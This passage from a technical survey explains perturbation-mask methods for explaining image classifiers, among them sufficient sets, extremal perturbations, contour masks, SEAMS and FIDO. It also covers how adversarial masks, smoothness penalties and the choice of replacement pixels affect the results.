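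The sufficient sets that ReX finds are small, averaging about 4% of the picture across three classifiers and three datasets in Kelly and Chockler's experiments. They only have to restore the top class, at any confidence. For one photograph of a washbasin, the classifier's confidence was 0.04 on the sufficient set and 0.6 on the full picture. Regions that were both sufficient and necessary, and that also restored the original confidence, took up about 53% of the picture on average. The number and size of sufficient regions therefore mean little unless the confidence threshold is given too. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which uses ReX to compare classifiers, states that its sets are only approximately minimal and not necessarily the smallest.

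*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) replaces the square patches of Shitole and colleagues with segments that follow the image's content, and uses beam search to find as many minimal sufficient sets per image as it can. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) applies sufficient and complete explanations to medical images.

*DD-CAM* (2026) searches among a network's internal units instead of the image's pixels, with a technique programmers use to shrink a failing test case. It guarantees that no single unit in the result is redundant, but a smaller sufficient set may still exist elsewhere, as with the subsets of Carter and colleagues.

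*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) also learns a mask, directly optimising a soft mask for a compact set of pixels that preserves a chosen output of the model. A preservation search like this can find alternative regions if one hides the first region permanently and runs the search again, as Carter and colleagues do with their greedy method. But the second run can only find regions that don't overlap the first, and Shitole and colleagues found more than twice as many sufficient regions on average when they allowed regions to share even one patch.

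## Controlling the mask's size and shape, and keeping out adversarial masks

The deletion objective rewards any mask that lowers the class score, even one that doesn't hide the object. Gradient descent can end at an adversarial mask, which changes the prediction by creating a pattern that causes the network to err. The preservation objective has the same weakness, because a pattern can also raise the score. An adversarial mask exposes a flaw in the network, but it doesn't show which parts of the image the prediction depends on, and the change it causes isn't a joint effect of hiding regions.

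### Why an unrestricted mask can fool the network

Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to alter the prediction. Optimizing a mask allows less freedom than designing such an image directly, because a mask can only move each pixel towards its replacement. But a photograph has so many pixels that selecting which ones to move still leaves a lot of freedom.

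Suppose a picture has 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all, and fading any pixel by 5% changes the raw class score by 0.0004, upwards for a random half of the pixels and downwards for the other half. If a mask fades the whole picture by 5%, these changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.09. If it fades only the pixels whose fading lowers the score, the changes add up to a drop of about 10. The second mask hides only 2.5% of the picture on average, probably less than the object covers, so an area penalty won't discourage it.

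Fong and Vedaldi show two masks that went wrong in this way, both of which lowered the probabilities of GoogLeNet's top five classes. In one photograph, a mask using a constant colour as the replacement left a pole in place and added sharp, unnatural shapes to the sky. In the other, a mask combining constant colour, noise and blur added elaborate swirls along the rim of a cup. Fong and Vedaldi consider constant colours and noise riskier than blur because both can create sharp contrasts.

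Dabkowski and Gal give a more extreme example. Their classifier recognised a tabby cat with high confidence until they multiplied the picture by an adversarial mask. The mask changed the picture so little that a person could hardly see the difference.

The problem is worse for finer masks because the search covers more possible patterns. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers*, this was one of the main obstacles to learning high-resolution masks, which is why earlier methods used grids of 7 by 7 or 28 by 28 cells.

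### The 2017 safeguards and what they cost

Fong and Vedaldi's full objective adds a smoothness penalty and random shifts to the basic deletion objective:

$$\min_{m}\; \lambda_1 \sum_u \bigl(1-m(u)\bigr) + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\bigl[f_c\bigl(\Phi(x_0(\cdot-\tau), M)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The second sum is the total variation, with the differences between neighbouring mask values raised to the power $\beta$ instead of squared. The last term is the class probability, averaged over small random shifts $\tau$ of the picture. $M$ is the low-resolution mask $m$, enlarged and smoothed, and $\Phi$ applies it to the picture. The standard settings are $\lambda_1 = 0.0001$, $\lambda_2 = 0.01$ and $\beta = 3$.

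**Total variation** heavily penalizes scattered patterns. A hidden cell surrounded by visible ones differs from four neighbours by 1, so it adds a penalty of 0.04, 400 times its area penalty. A hundred such cells add 4, more than the deletion could gain, since a probability can fall by at most 1. A solid block of 10 by 10 cells has only 40 differences along its edge and adds 0.4. Cubing the differences also lowers the penalty for soft edges. Going from visible to hidden in four equal steps adds $4 \times (1/4)^3 = 1/16$ as much as doing it in one.

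**A low-resolution mask** makes groups of pixels fade together. Each cell of the 28-by-28 grid controls 64 pixels, whose effects on the score mostly cancel in the example above. Even before smoothing, the best pattern of 5% fading therefore lowers the raw score by about 1 instead of 10.

**Random jitter** shifts the picture relative to the mask by up to three pixels, with a new shift at each step, so a pattern tuned to individual pixels no longer lines up with them. If the horizontal and vertical shifts vary separately, each mask value acts on 16 different pixels during the search. In the same example, jitter alone would reduce the best drop from 10 to about 2, even for a full-resolution mask.

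These measures don't rule out adversarial masks. The settings listed for the sky picture include the standard weights on area and smoothness, so that level of total variation penalty wasn't enough to prevent an adversarial mask when the replacement was a constant colour.

Fong and Vedaldi checked whether their ordinary masks relied on fine patterns. They blurred each learned mask further, turned it into 0s and 1s with a threshold, and applied it to the picture with constant colour, noise and blur in turn. Across 5,000 ImageNet pictures, the class probability fell quickly with all three as the hidden region grew. An adversarial pattern would be unlikely to survive these changes, so the result is a decent sign that most of the masks marked real evidence, although hiding any large enough region would also lower the probability.

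The safeguards reduce the mask's detail. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method failed to highlight very small objects, which they attribute to the area and smoothness penalties. The coarse grid probably contributes too. If a single fully hidden cell is enlarged to 8 by 8 pixels and then blurred with a 5-pixel Gaussian, the mask hides only about a third of the picture's content at the centre of that block. Dabkowski and Gal argue more broadly that a mask learned for one picture overfits to it and needs a large smoothness penalty to keep out adversarial patterns, which makes the mask blurry and imprecise.

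Total variation also makes distant regions harder to combine. Suppose two robins each cover 5 by 5 cells, with a gap of four cells of branch between them. Hiding only the birds, with sharp edges, gives a combined area and smoothness penalty of 0.405. Hiding the birds and the gap as one block lowers the penalty to 0.387, because the block has a shorter edge. The mask with the lower penalty includes the branch, so its effect on the classifier's score is not the joint effect of the two birds alone.

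Published masks seem to show this bias. In *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi compared their newer masks with the 2017 ones on about 60 ImageNet pictures. The 2017 masks always formed one connected region and could not pick out several objects of the same class, which they attribute to the smoothness penalty. The starting circle may be partly responsible, since it is also a single region. The comparison was by eye, and the two sets of masks explained different networks. Even so, the result counts somewhat against the claim that the 2017 method takes the joint effect of different regions into account. The penalties discourage separate regions, although the mask's format allows them.

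Later methods have kept some form of smoothing. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) notes that unrestricted masks produce artefacts. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022), which optimises a whole sequence of masks, applies a Gaussian filter to each mask after every step instead of penalising total variation. This prevents the masked image from having sharp edges that were absent from the original. For finer masks, *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes bilateral total variation, which discourages changes in the mask between neighbouring pixels of similar colour, so that the mask's edges can follow the object's.

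*EXP-CAM* (2025) reports that an area penalty alone often leaves scattered speckles, so it adds a total variation penalty. It also penalises $|m - m^2|$, which is 0.25 for a half-visible pixel and zero for a fully visible or fully hidden one.

### Why the weights are hard to choose

Fong and colleagues object that the score, area and smoothness are "not commensurate", so the trade-off between them has no clear meaning. Different weights produce different masks, and the objective doesn't determine which is right.

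The same weights can have different effects depending on the scale of the class score and the resolution of the mask. An area penalty of 0.01 is substantial when the class score is a probability, but negligible when it is a raw score of 20. Doubling the grid from 28 by 28 to 56 by 56 cells quadruples the number of cells in an object but only doubles the length of its edge in cells, so with unchanged weights, the penalty on its area quadruples while the penalty on a sharp edge doubles.

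A penalty can also skip some sizes entirely. The table gives the best score for each number of visible regions in the three earlier examples:

| Regions kept | $f$: either bird is enough | $g$: both parts are needed | $h$: the effects add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose a preservation search applies a penalty of $\lambda$ for each visible region. For $g$, keeping one region scores better than keeping none only if $\lambda$ is below 0.1, and better than keeping two only if $\lambda$ is above 0.8. No $\lambda$ satisfies both conditions, so the search would never return a single region as its best answer.

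Fixing the size instead gives one best mask for each size. If the effects of equal-sized regions add up, the best mask takes the most important regions first, and each further region adds no more to the score than the one before. For $g$, the gains are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The jump at the second region suggests that the head and body work together. We can also distinguish $f$, $g$ and $h$ by the three columns, which we could not do with either Shapley values or the hybrid objective. In a real photograph, however, restrictions on the mask's shape could also cause a jump.

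### Extremal perturbations

The method that Fong and colleagues call extremal perturbations uses such an area constraint. For each fraction $a$ of the picture, it looks for the mask of that size that preserves the highest raw class score:

$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \sum_u m(u) = a|\Omega|}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; f_c(m \otimes x_0)$$

Here $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels, $m \otimes x_0$ is the picture with the mask applied, and $\mathcal{M}$ is a fixed family of smooth masks. The optimization no longer trades off the score against area and smoothness, because every candidate mask has the same area and is smooth enough.

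Enforcing an exact area during gradient descent is difficult, so the method replaces the constraint with a penalty on the sorted mask values. For example, a five-pixel image might have the mask (0.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.8, 0.2) and a target area of 40%, or two pixels.

1. Sort the values in increasing order, which gives (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9).
2. Write down the ideal sorted mask for this area, which is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1).
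3. Add up the squared differences: 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.26.

Backpropagation then sends each difference back to the pixel it came from. The penalty pushes 0.9 and 0.8 up towards 1 and the others down towards 0, with the strongest push on 0.4. The penalty therefore also discourages partly visible pixels. For example, a mask with 0.4 everywhere has the right average but a penalty of 1.20.

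The penalty still needs a weight, but Fong and colleagues make it as large as their numerical precision allows. They expect the mask to meet the area constraint almost exactly, so that the choice of weight hardly matters. Sarpong and Commey also say that the hard area constraint removes the sensitivity to $\lambda$.

A smooth mask needs some intermediate values along its edge, so it can never exactly match the ideal vector of 0s and 1s. Fong and colleagues note in the supplement that the penalty therefore favours short edges and compact masks, which they consider a benefit. But the penalty is also slightly higher for two separate regions than for one of the same total area, and increasing its weight strengthens the preference for a single region.

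To build smooth masks, the method starts from a coarse mask $\bar{m}$ and spreads each value over its surroundings with a kernel $k$. Ordinary smoothing takes an average, which stops small regions from becoming fully visible. In one dimension, averaging with weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) turns a single 1 among zeros into 0.5. Fong and colleagues take the maximum instead:

$$m(u) = \max_{v}\; k(u-v)\,\bar{m}(v)$$

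With the kernel (0.5, 1, 0.5), the same 1 becomes (0.5, 1, 0.5), so the centre stays fully visible and the edge is gradual. The resulting mask provably never changes more abruptly than the kernel does.

A plain maximum passes its gradient only to the cell with the largest value, which slows learning. The method therefore uses a smooth maximum, a weighted average that gives the largest values the most weight. At the paper's setting, the smooth maximum of 0.9 and 0.8 is about 0.89, with 88% of the weight on the larger value. The smaller value still receives some gradient and can become the larger one later.

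The resulting masks can mark separate objects of the same class. But they remain extremely smooth, as *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* points out, so they still capture thin or finely detailed evidence poorly. *SSplain* (2025), a method for eye photographs of premature infants, also places a hard constraint on the mask, in this case on sparsity, but leaves smoothness as a weighted penalty so that the mask can follow blood vessels.

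### What the area sweep shows

Fong and colleagues learn a separate mask at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the picture, with 1,600 gradient steps for each. They then report the smallest area that keeps the score above a threshold $t$:

$$a^* = \min\{a : f_c(m_a \otimes x_0) \ge t\}$$

By default, $t$ is the raw score of the whole picture.

Solving for each size separately lets a larger mask leave out parts of the smaller one, which is useful for capturing joint effects. In the earlier picture, the best single region is A, which scores 0.85, but the best pair is B and C, which scores 0.95. A greedy search that adds regions one at a time would keep A and find a pair that scores only 0.90.

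The sweep also produced the earlier result that, below $a^*$, larger masks scored at least as high as smaller ones for 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images. The roughly 60 examples in the supplement indicate how demanding this test is. About a third of them reach $a^*$ at 5% or 10%, which leaves no two areas to compare. Nearly half reach it at 20%, which leaves only 5% and 10% to compare. If these examples are typical and the test used the same areas, about 60% of images would pass even if their scores came in random order. The actual figure is much higher, so the ordering is real, but the result gives little information about how the score changes over many sizes.

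For the porcupine image whose best 15% scored higher than the whole picture, hiding the best 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything. This suggests that no intact copy of the evidence remained outside the mask. The best 15% may have scored higher because the surroundings contained evidence against a porcupine, or because the search, which maximizes the score, found a mask shape that adds evidence of its own. Smooth masks make the second explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

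#### Would a smaller mask really fail?

Fong and colleagues' claim that no smaller mask reaches the threshold applies only to masks in the smooth family, even if every $m_a$ is the true optimum. A smaller adversarial mask might well reach the same score.

The claim is also only as precise as the tested sizes allow. An $a^*$ of 20% means that the search failed at 10%, but 11% might have been enough.

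The main gap is that the search may not find the true optimum. In the earlier example with regions A, B and C and a threshold of 0.8, A alone is sufficient, with a score of 0.85. But the search starts with everything visible, where fading A lowers the score less than fading B or C. If the area penalty settles the ranking of regions at this early stage, the one-region mask keeps B or C and scores only 0.40, while the two-region mask keeps both B and C and scores 0.95. The sweep would then wrongly indicate that two regions are necessary.

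The sorted penalty can make such a mistake hard to undo. To swap a visible region for a hidden one, the search must pass through intermediate values, where the penalty is higher. Fong and colleagues also double the penalty's weight twice during each run. Momentum and the smooth maximum may carry the search past some of these higher-penalty values. The beam search by Shitole and colleagues often found small sufficient regions where I-GOS had not, so gradient methods can miss such regions in practice, although that comparison did not include extremal perturbations.

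A high raw score also doesn't ensure that the class still ranks first, because the scores of rival classes may have risen too. This matters for an experiment in which Fong and colleagues applied the area constraint to the 528 channels of a GoogLeNet layer, where each channel responds to a particular kind of feature. They looked for the fewest channels that could match the original raw score with the rest set to zero. For 17 of the roughly 40 images shown in the supplement, a single channel was enough. It is hard to believe that the other 527 contributed nothing. Removing almost all the channels gives the later layers an input unlike any in training, and a smoothness constraint can't be applied because channels have no neighbouring positions.

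### Drawing an outline

Another way to keep out fine patterns is to give the mask too few adjustable numbers to create them. Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*, describe a mask by its outline. They choose a centre and give the distance from the centre to the edge in each direction $\theta$:

$$r(\theta) = r_0 + \mathrm{Re}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k e^{ik\theta}$$

The first term gives a circle, and the others add waves to its edge. The outline needs two coordinates for the centre, one number for the basic radius and two for each of the $K$ complex coefficients $w_k$, or $2K + 3$ numbers. Their usual choice of $K = 5$ gives 13, compared with 784 for a 28-by-28 grid.

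A pixel at distance $\rho$ from the centre receives the mask value

$$m = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(r(\theta) - \rho)}}$$

where $s$ sets how sharp the edge is. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign in the exponent, which would hide the inside of the outline instead of the outside.) The search starts from a circle that covers about a fifth of the picture, with $s = 1$. At that sharpness, mask values range only from 0.62 at the centre to 0.29 in the corners. Every part of the picture is partly visible, so gradients can pull the outline towards evidence anywhere. The sharpness then rises to 100, which makes the mask almost binary.

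The objective resembles the hybrid one, but it compares the network's internal feature vectors instead of class scores. The region inside the outline should produce the same vector as the original picture, and the region outside should not. The mask therefore explains the network's overall representation of the picture, which may include objects other than the predicted class. A penalty on area keeps the outline small, and a penalty on $k^2|w_k|^2$ discourages a jagged edge.

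Karimzadeh and colleagues started the outline from nine places in a picture, and each time it settled on the same object with only minor differences in shape. They acknowledge that starting far from the object makes local optima more likely, particularly when the object has an irregular shape.

A single outline suits evidence that is close together, such as a robin's head and body, but it can't select two distant robins without including what lies between them. The region has to be star-shaped, meaning that a straight line from the centre to any point inside stays inside. If the centre is on one bird, the outline can reach the other only by including a strip of branch. With $K = 5$, that strip can't be thin, because the fastest wave completes five cycles around the centre, which makes a lobe roughly 36 degrees wide. At half the picture's width from the centre, such a lobe covers about a third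 of the picture's width. The mask therefore can't test the effect of hiding both birds but not the branch. It also can't have holes or deep notches.

Karimzadeh and colleagues therefore allow several outlines and give each pixel the largest of their mask values. Two outlines can select both robins and leave out the branch. The outlines have to start in different places, since identical outlines receive identical gradients and move identically. The penalty adds up the outlines' individual areas, which discourages overlap. But the user has to choose the number of outlines beforehand, and Karimzadeh and colleagues show a picture in which four outlines failed to cover the objects. Elongated objects remain difficult because the method favours rounded shapes.

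### Letting the search choose its own budget

SEAMS, the method introduced in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, goes the other way and gives every pixel its own mask value. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it adjusts 50,176 numbers $\ell$ plus a budget $\alpha$, which limits how much of the picture can stay visible:

$$u = \ln(1 + e^{\ell}), \qquad m = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{u}{\mathrm{mean}(u)},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

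The first step makes every value positive. The second rescales the values so that their average equals $\alpha$, then cuts off anything above 1.

Because of the rescaling, raising one pixel's value lowers the mask at every other pixel. Suppose four pixels have $u = (4, 2, 1, 1)$ and the budget is 0.5. The mean is 2, so the mask is (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25). If the first value rises to 12, the mean becomes 4 and the mask becomes (1, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125). The first pixel was already fully visible, so its mask value stays at 1, while the others halve. The mask now keeps 37.5% of the picture, so the budget sets only an upper limit on the area kept.

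The search chooses the budget $\alpha$ by minimising the squared change in the chosen output plus $2\alpha$. The budget starts at 0.25, and for a class probability it ended at an average of about 0.017 on ten test pictures with a small vision transformer. Users don't have to pick an area beforehand, but the objection from 2019 applies again, because the loss weighs an output error against area. Reducing the budget by one percentage point lowers the area penalty by 0.02, so if the probability was perfectly preserved before, the reduction lowers the loss as long as the probability changes by less than about 0.14. The weight of 2 also stays the same when the method preserves an internal feature vector instead of a probability, although the errors then have a different scale.

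SEAMS relies on random changes to the masked picture rather than a coarse grid or a smoothness penalty. Before the network processes the picture, SEAMS rotates it by up to 25 degrees, crops it, blurs it and shifts its colours. This is a much stronger form of the 2017 jitter, and it moves the picture and mask together, whereas the 2017 method moves the picture relative to the mask. A fine pattern in the mask therefore stays aligned with the photograph, but the network receives it at a different angle and scale each time, so the pattern is less likely to fool the network consistently.

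Repeated runs on the same network give similar masks, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.87. The paper calls this stability across random initialisations, but according to its appendix every $\ell$ starts at zero, so the runs apparently differ only in the random changes made during each run. They don't test whether another starting mask would lead to a different sufficient region. The similarity is still some evidence against adversarial masks, since *Ablation Path Saliency* observes that stable, faithful masks tend to agree while adversarial contributions average out.

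The uniform start helps with some joint effects. Every pixel begins one-quarter visible, so if the classifier needs a robin's head and body together, revealing more of either part already raises the score. In the example $g$, the slope is 0.225 for each part and 0.1 for the branch.

The mask can represent any combination of pixels, however far apart. Yet in fourteen ImageNet pictures with several objects of the same class, such as a basket of strawberries, SEAMS tended to keep one or a few of the objects. *What Pixels Are Enough?* presents this as the intended result of looking for sufficient evidence, so the limit comes from the preservation objective rather than the mask's format.

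## What is shown in place of the hidden pixels

A classifier needs a complete image, so a mask must replace the pixels it hides with something. The drop $D(H)$ from hiding a group of regions and the joint effect $J$ therefore both compare the original image with one particular replacement. A different replacement can change the size of $J$ and even its sign.

Take the two robins, $f$, where either bird is enough, and the single robin, $g$, where the classifier needs both the head and the body. Suppose we can hide regions in three ways:

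- Grey removes a region completely.
- A weak blur leaves every part of a bird recognisable.
- Generated content continues whatever is visible. It paints a body under a visible head and a head on a visible body, but only foliage where there is no trace of a bird nearby.

| Replacement | Joint effect of A and B in $f$ | Joint effect of A and B in $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Weak blur | 0 | 0 |
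| Generated content | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The sign changes in the last column because the generated content restores the head or the body when only one of them is hidden. Hiding either part alone then leaves the score unchanged, while hiding both lowers it by 0.9. The classifier still needs both parts, but they now look as if one could substitute for the other.

### Constant colour, noise and blur

Dabkowski and Gal argue that every way of removing evidence from a picture also adds some, which they call introduced evidence. For example, a green patch may suggest grass and so raise the probability of classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe".

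Replacement pixels can create a joint effect by adding evidence of their own. Suppose one small green patch leaves the probability of "robin" unchanged, but two make the picture look like a meadow and lower that probability by 0.3. The measured joint effect is then 0.3, even if the patches hid only empty sky.

Black patches have a similar effect. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) divided ImageNet photographs into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out half of the squares at random. ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Many black squares together look like a crossword, even though a single one doesn't. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. They found similar bias when they filled the squares with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour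 for each picture, or noise in which each pixel had a random colour.

Blur reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, and it can also leave evidence of the class visible. Dabkowski and Gal point to seashores and mountains, whose broad shapes and colours survive blurring. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell the class of many photographs after blurring the whole image. (Their blur had a nominal standard deviation of 10 pixels, but they cut the filter off 10 pixels from its centre, which reduces the actual standard deviation to below 6.) When blurring a region has little effect, the region may be unimportant, or the classifier may still recognise what is in it.

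Dabkowski and Gal varied the replacement while training their masking network. They used a strong blur for the hidden pixels half the time, chosen at random, and otherwise a random colour with added noise. They report that this greatly improved the masks. A region then has to matter on average over many replacements, so evidence that one colour happens to introduce counts for less. But the average can also combine a large effect under one replacement with no effect under another.

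### Predictions on unfamiliar pictures

Most classifiers are not trained on pictures with grey or black holes. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, examine how the equivalent problem affects explanations of text classifiers. They accept that when a given trained model's output drops after part of the input is replaced, the replacement caused the drop. By the same reasoning, $J$ is a real property of the classifier for any replacement we choose.

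Hase and colleagues object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output also depends on accidents such as the random weights that training started from. They imagine a model that learns to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To explain a judgement, someone replaces the word with a placeholder and compares the two outputs. The placeholder never occurred in training, so the model never learned what to output for it, yet every explanation depends on that output.

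The same could happen with the robins. Two networks trained on the same photographs from different starting weights might agree on almost every natural picture but respond differently to a grey patch, and so give different joint effects. Hase and colleagues tested only text, so their experiments don't show how large this difference is for images.

They address this by making the edited inputs familiar to the model, adding to each training batch a second copy of every text with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of it left in place at random. The resulting models were much more robust to missing words, and their accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. Jain and colleagues had similar success with ResNet-50 after retraining it on pictures with half of their patches blacked out. But retraining produces a different classifier, so this method helps only people who can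 still choose how to train the classifier they will use.

Without retraining, ResNet-50 often changed its prediction even when Jain and colleagues removed the least salient patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original class.

They also tested learned masks directly, using the 2017 deletion objective with a 14-by-14 grid and a black replacement instead of the blur that Fong and Vedaldi mostly used. Blacking out the patches that the masks ranked highest changed ResNet-50's predictions no faster than blacking out random patches. This is a serious warning about black replacements, but weaker evidence against learned masks in general. The same biased replacement was used in both the search and the test, and random patches already ruined the predictions so quickly that a good mask had little room to do better.

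#### Removing patches without replacing them

Vision transformers make it possible to leave out part of a picture entirely. They divide the picture into patches, usually of 16 by 16 pixels, and turn each into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's contents and position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens for the hidden patches and kept the others with their original positions.

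A small vision transformer treated this way often kept its prediction after losing large parts of the picture, and when the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. Part of the improvement comes from the architecture, since the transformer was also less affected than ResNet-50 by blacked-out patches, but dropping the tokens helped further. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives more examples of partly hidden pictures that transformers classify correctly and ResNet-50 does not.

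Dropping tokens would work well for occlusion or greedy removal, but not for an ordinary learned mask, because a token is either present or absent and gradient descent requires values in between. For this reason, Jain and colleagues could not use it for their own learned masks. *What Pixels Are Enough?* mentions one attempt to solve this problem, Vision DiffMask, which learns a preservation mask for vision transformers through differentiable patch selection.

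Even a classifier that can process missing input may not respond to it sensibly. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that XGBoost, a method for tabular data with built-in support for missing values, showed more bias on two datasets when it used that support. The paper proposes recalibrating the classifier's outputs, which takes less computation than retraining but still changes the classifier.

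### FIDO: sampled masks and generated content

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, tried to keep the edited picture realistic. They wanted to find the region that would change the prediction most if something else plausible stood in its place. For a hidden region $r$, the quantity of interest is the class probability averaged over everything that might plausibly be there:

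$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\bigl[p(c \mid x_r, x_{\setminus r})\bigr]$$

Here $x_{\setminus r}$ is the visible part, and a generative network supplies the possible contents $x_r$. The search, called FIDO, works as follows:

1. Give each pixel $u$ a probability $\theta_u$ of staying visible, starting at 0.5. To keep the map smooth, store the probabilities on a grid of 56 by 56 and enlarge it to the size of the picture.
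2. Draw a batch of masks in which every pixel is either 0 or 1 according to its probability.
3. For each mask, let the generative network fill the hidden pixels on the basis of the visible ones.
4. Run the classifier on the filled pictures and compute the log-odds of the class.
5. Add a penalty for the size of the region, average the loss over the batch, and adjust the probabilities by gradient descent.
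6. Repeat for 300 batches. The final probabilities are the explanation.

For the preservation objective, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \theta}\Bigl[-s_c(\hat{x}) + \lambda \sum_u m(u)\Bigr]$$

where $s_c$ is the log-odds. (The printed formulas for deletion and preservation have their size penalties the wrong way round, which would favour large regions.)

Step 5 needs a slope, and a draw of 0 or 1 has none. Raising a probability from 0.50 to 0.51 leaves most draws exactly as they were. FIDO therefore uses the Concrete relaxation, which computes each mask value as

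$$m = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} + \ln\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right]\right)$$

with a random number $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 and a temperature $t$ of 0.1. At $\theta = 0.5$, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.6 gives a mask value of 0.98 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.4 gives 0.02. The pixel is almost completely visible or hidden, but its value changes smoothly with $\theta$, so backpropagation can adjust the probability. The resulting gradients are only approximately right.

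#### What sampling adds to the search

According to Chang and colleagues, the 2017 method searches only around its current mask, while random masks cover a much larger set of combinations. This difference could matter for joint effects. In the two-class example, gradient descent from a half-hidden picture restored both birds because the softmax had levelled off.

Now suppose each robin has one probability of being visible, 0.5, and every sample shows it completely or not at all. Robin B is missing from half of the samples, and in those, hiding A lowers the class probability by 0.49. The average slope for A is about 0.25, which exceeds the cost of 0.2 for hiding a bird, so the search hides both. (This uses the probability as the class score. With FIDO's log-odds, the two birds' effects simply add up here.)

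Real FIDO masks differ from this example because each pixel is drawn separately. At the start, each robin is a mix of visible and hidden pixels. For a bird of just 100 pixels, the chance that a mask hides all of it is about 1 in $10^{30}$. The early samples therefore test many combinations of pixels but hardly any combinations of whole birds. A whole bird disappears only once the probabilities of showing its pixels have all fallen.

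Independent draws also can't represent a choice between alternatives. If each of the two robins were drawn as a whole with probability 0.5, a quarter of the masks would show neither. A preservation search does better by always showing the same bird.

Chang and colleagues also contrast FIDO with the method of Zintgraf and colleagues, which fills one window at a time. FIDO can hide both robins at once, so the generative network has to fill each place without using the other bird as a guide. Chang and colleagues present this ability to model interactions between separate regions as a main difference between the methods, along with FIDO's search requiring less computation.

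#### How FIDO performed

Chang and colleagues compared three simple replacements (average colour, blur and random colours) with three that depend on the visible pixels. The strongest of these was CA, a network already trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. In one test on 1,971 ImageNet photographs, CA gave the smallest share of marked region outside the box that people had drawn around the object.

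They treat this share as a measure of artifacts, but a classifier can also use evidence outside the object. In one of their examples, the map for a fish marks part of the surrounding net, which they believe the classifier used. Any net pixels outside the box would count as artifacts.

Another test, on 1,533 correctly classified photographs, replaced pixels with CA content in order of importance and counted how many it took to lower the log-odds by a given amount. FIDO with CA needed the fewest. It had an advantage because its search had used the same infill as the test, but FIDO with the two weaker context-based fills also did better than with the simple replacements. The comparison with the 2017 method is less convincing because both methods had the same size penalty, and Chang and colleagues observe elsewhere that the 2017 method needs one about five times as large to give visually comparable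 maps.

A test without infill gives a better idea of where the improvement comes from. It cuts out the tightest box around the marked region, enlarges it to full size and runs the classifier. The score is the logarithm of the box's share of the picture, counted as at least 5%, minus the logarithm of the class probability. Lower is better. On 1,000 photographs, the results were:

| Replacement | 2017 search | FIDO search |
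|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1.097 | 0.763 |
| Random colours | 0.912 | 0.784 |
| CA infill | 0.535 | −0.092 |

Sampling improved the score with every replacement, and CA infill improved it with both searches. Combining the two did much better than either change alone. The 2017 search doesn't suit infill well because it produces half-visible pixels, which are neither missing nor available to the generative network. Chang and colleagues therefore had to apply a threshold to the mask first, and the table gives the best result of the eight thresholds they tried.

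Deletion produced more artifacts than preservation, especially with the average colour as the replacement. Chang and colleagues show this in examples but don't measure how often it happens. They suspect that deletion is too easy, because raising the probability of any of the other 999 classes lowers that of the original one, while preservation has to keep one particular class probable. They used preservation for the remaining experiments.

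### When the infill restores the evidence

A realistic fill can make an important region appear unimportant. If the generative network redraws a hidden head from the visible body, the classifier's score barely changes. Chang and colleagues found that after random pixels were removed from 1,000 photographs, the class probability stayed higher with their two strongest generative fills than with any other replacement. They count this as a success, since removing random pixels shouldn't destroy the object. But such a fill may also restore regions that the mask search hid on purpose.

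Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, make this objection. They accept that generative fills reduce false positives, but argue that they also cause false negatives, because the generated pixels resemble the originals too closely. They propose using knockoffs, a statistical tool that Barber and Candès introduced in 2015 for selecting variables. A knockoff of a picture is an artificial counterpart with two properties:

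- Swapping any set of pixels with their knockoffs leaves the statistics of the data unchanged, so the mixed picture should still be plausible.
- The knockoff adds no information about the class beyond what the original picture contains.

The knockoff should meet these conditions while being as uncorrelated with the original as possible. To make one, Popescu and colleagues blank out one pixel, pass the image through a network that compresses and reconstructs it, and keep the reconstructed value of that pixel. They repeat this for every pixel, leaving the earlier replacements in place. FIDO then searches for a mask, using the finished knockoff as the replacement image.

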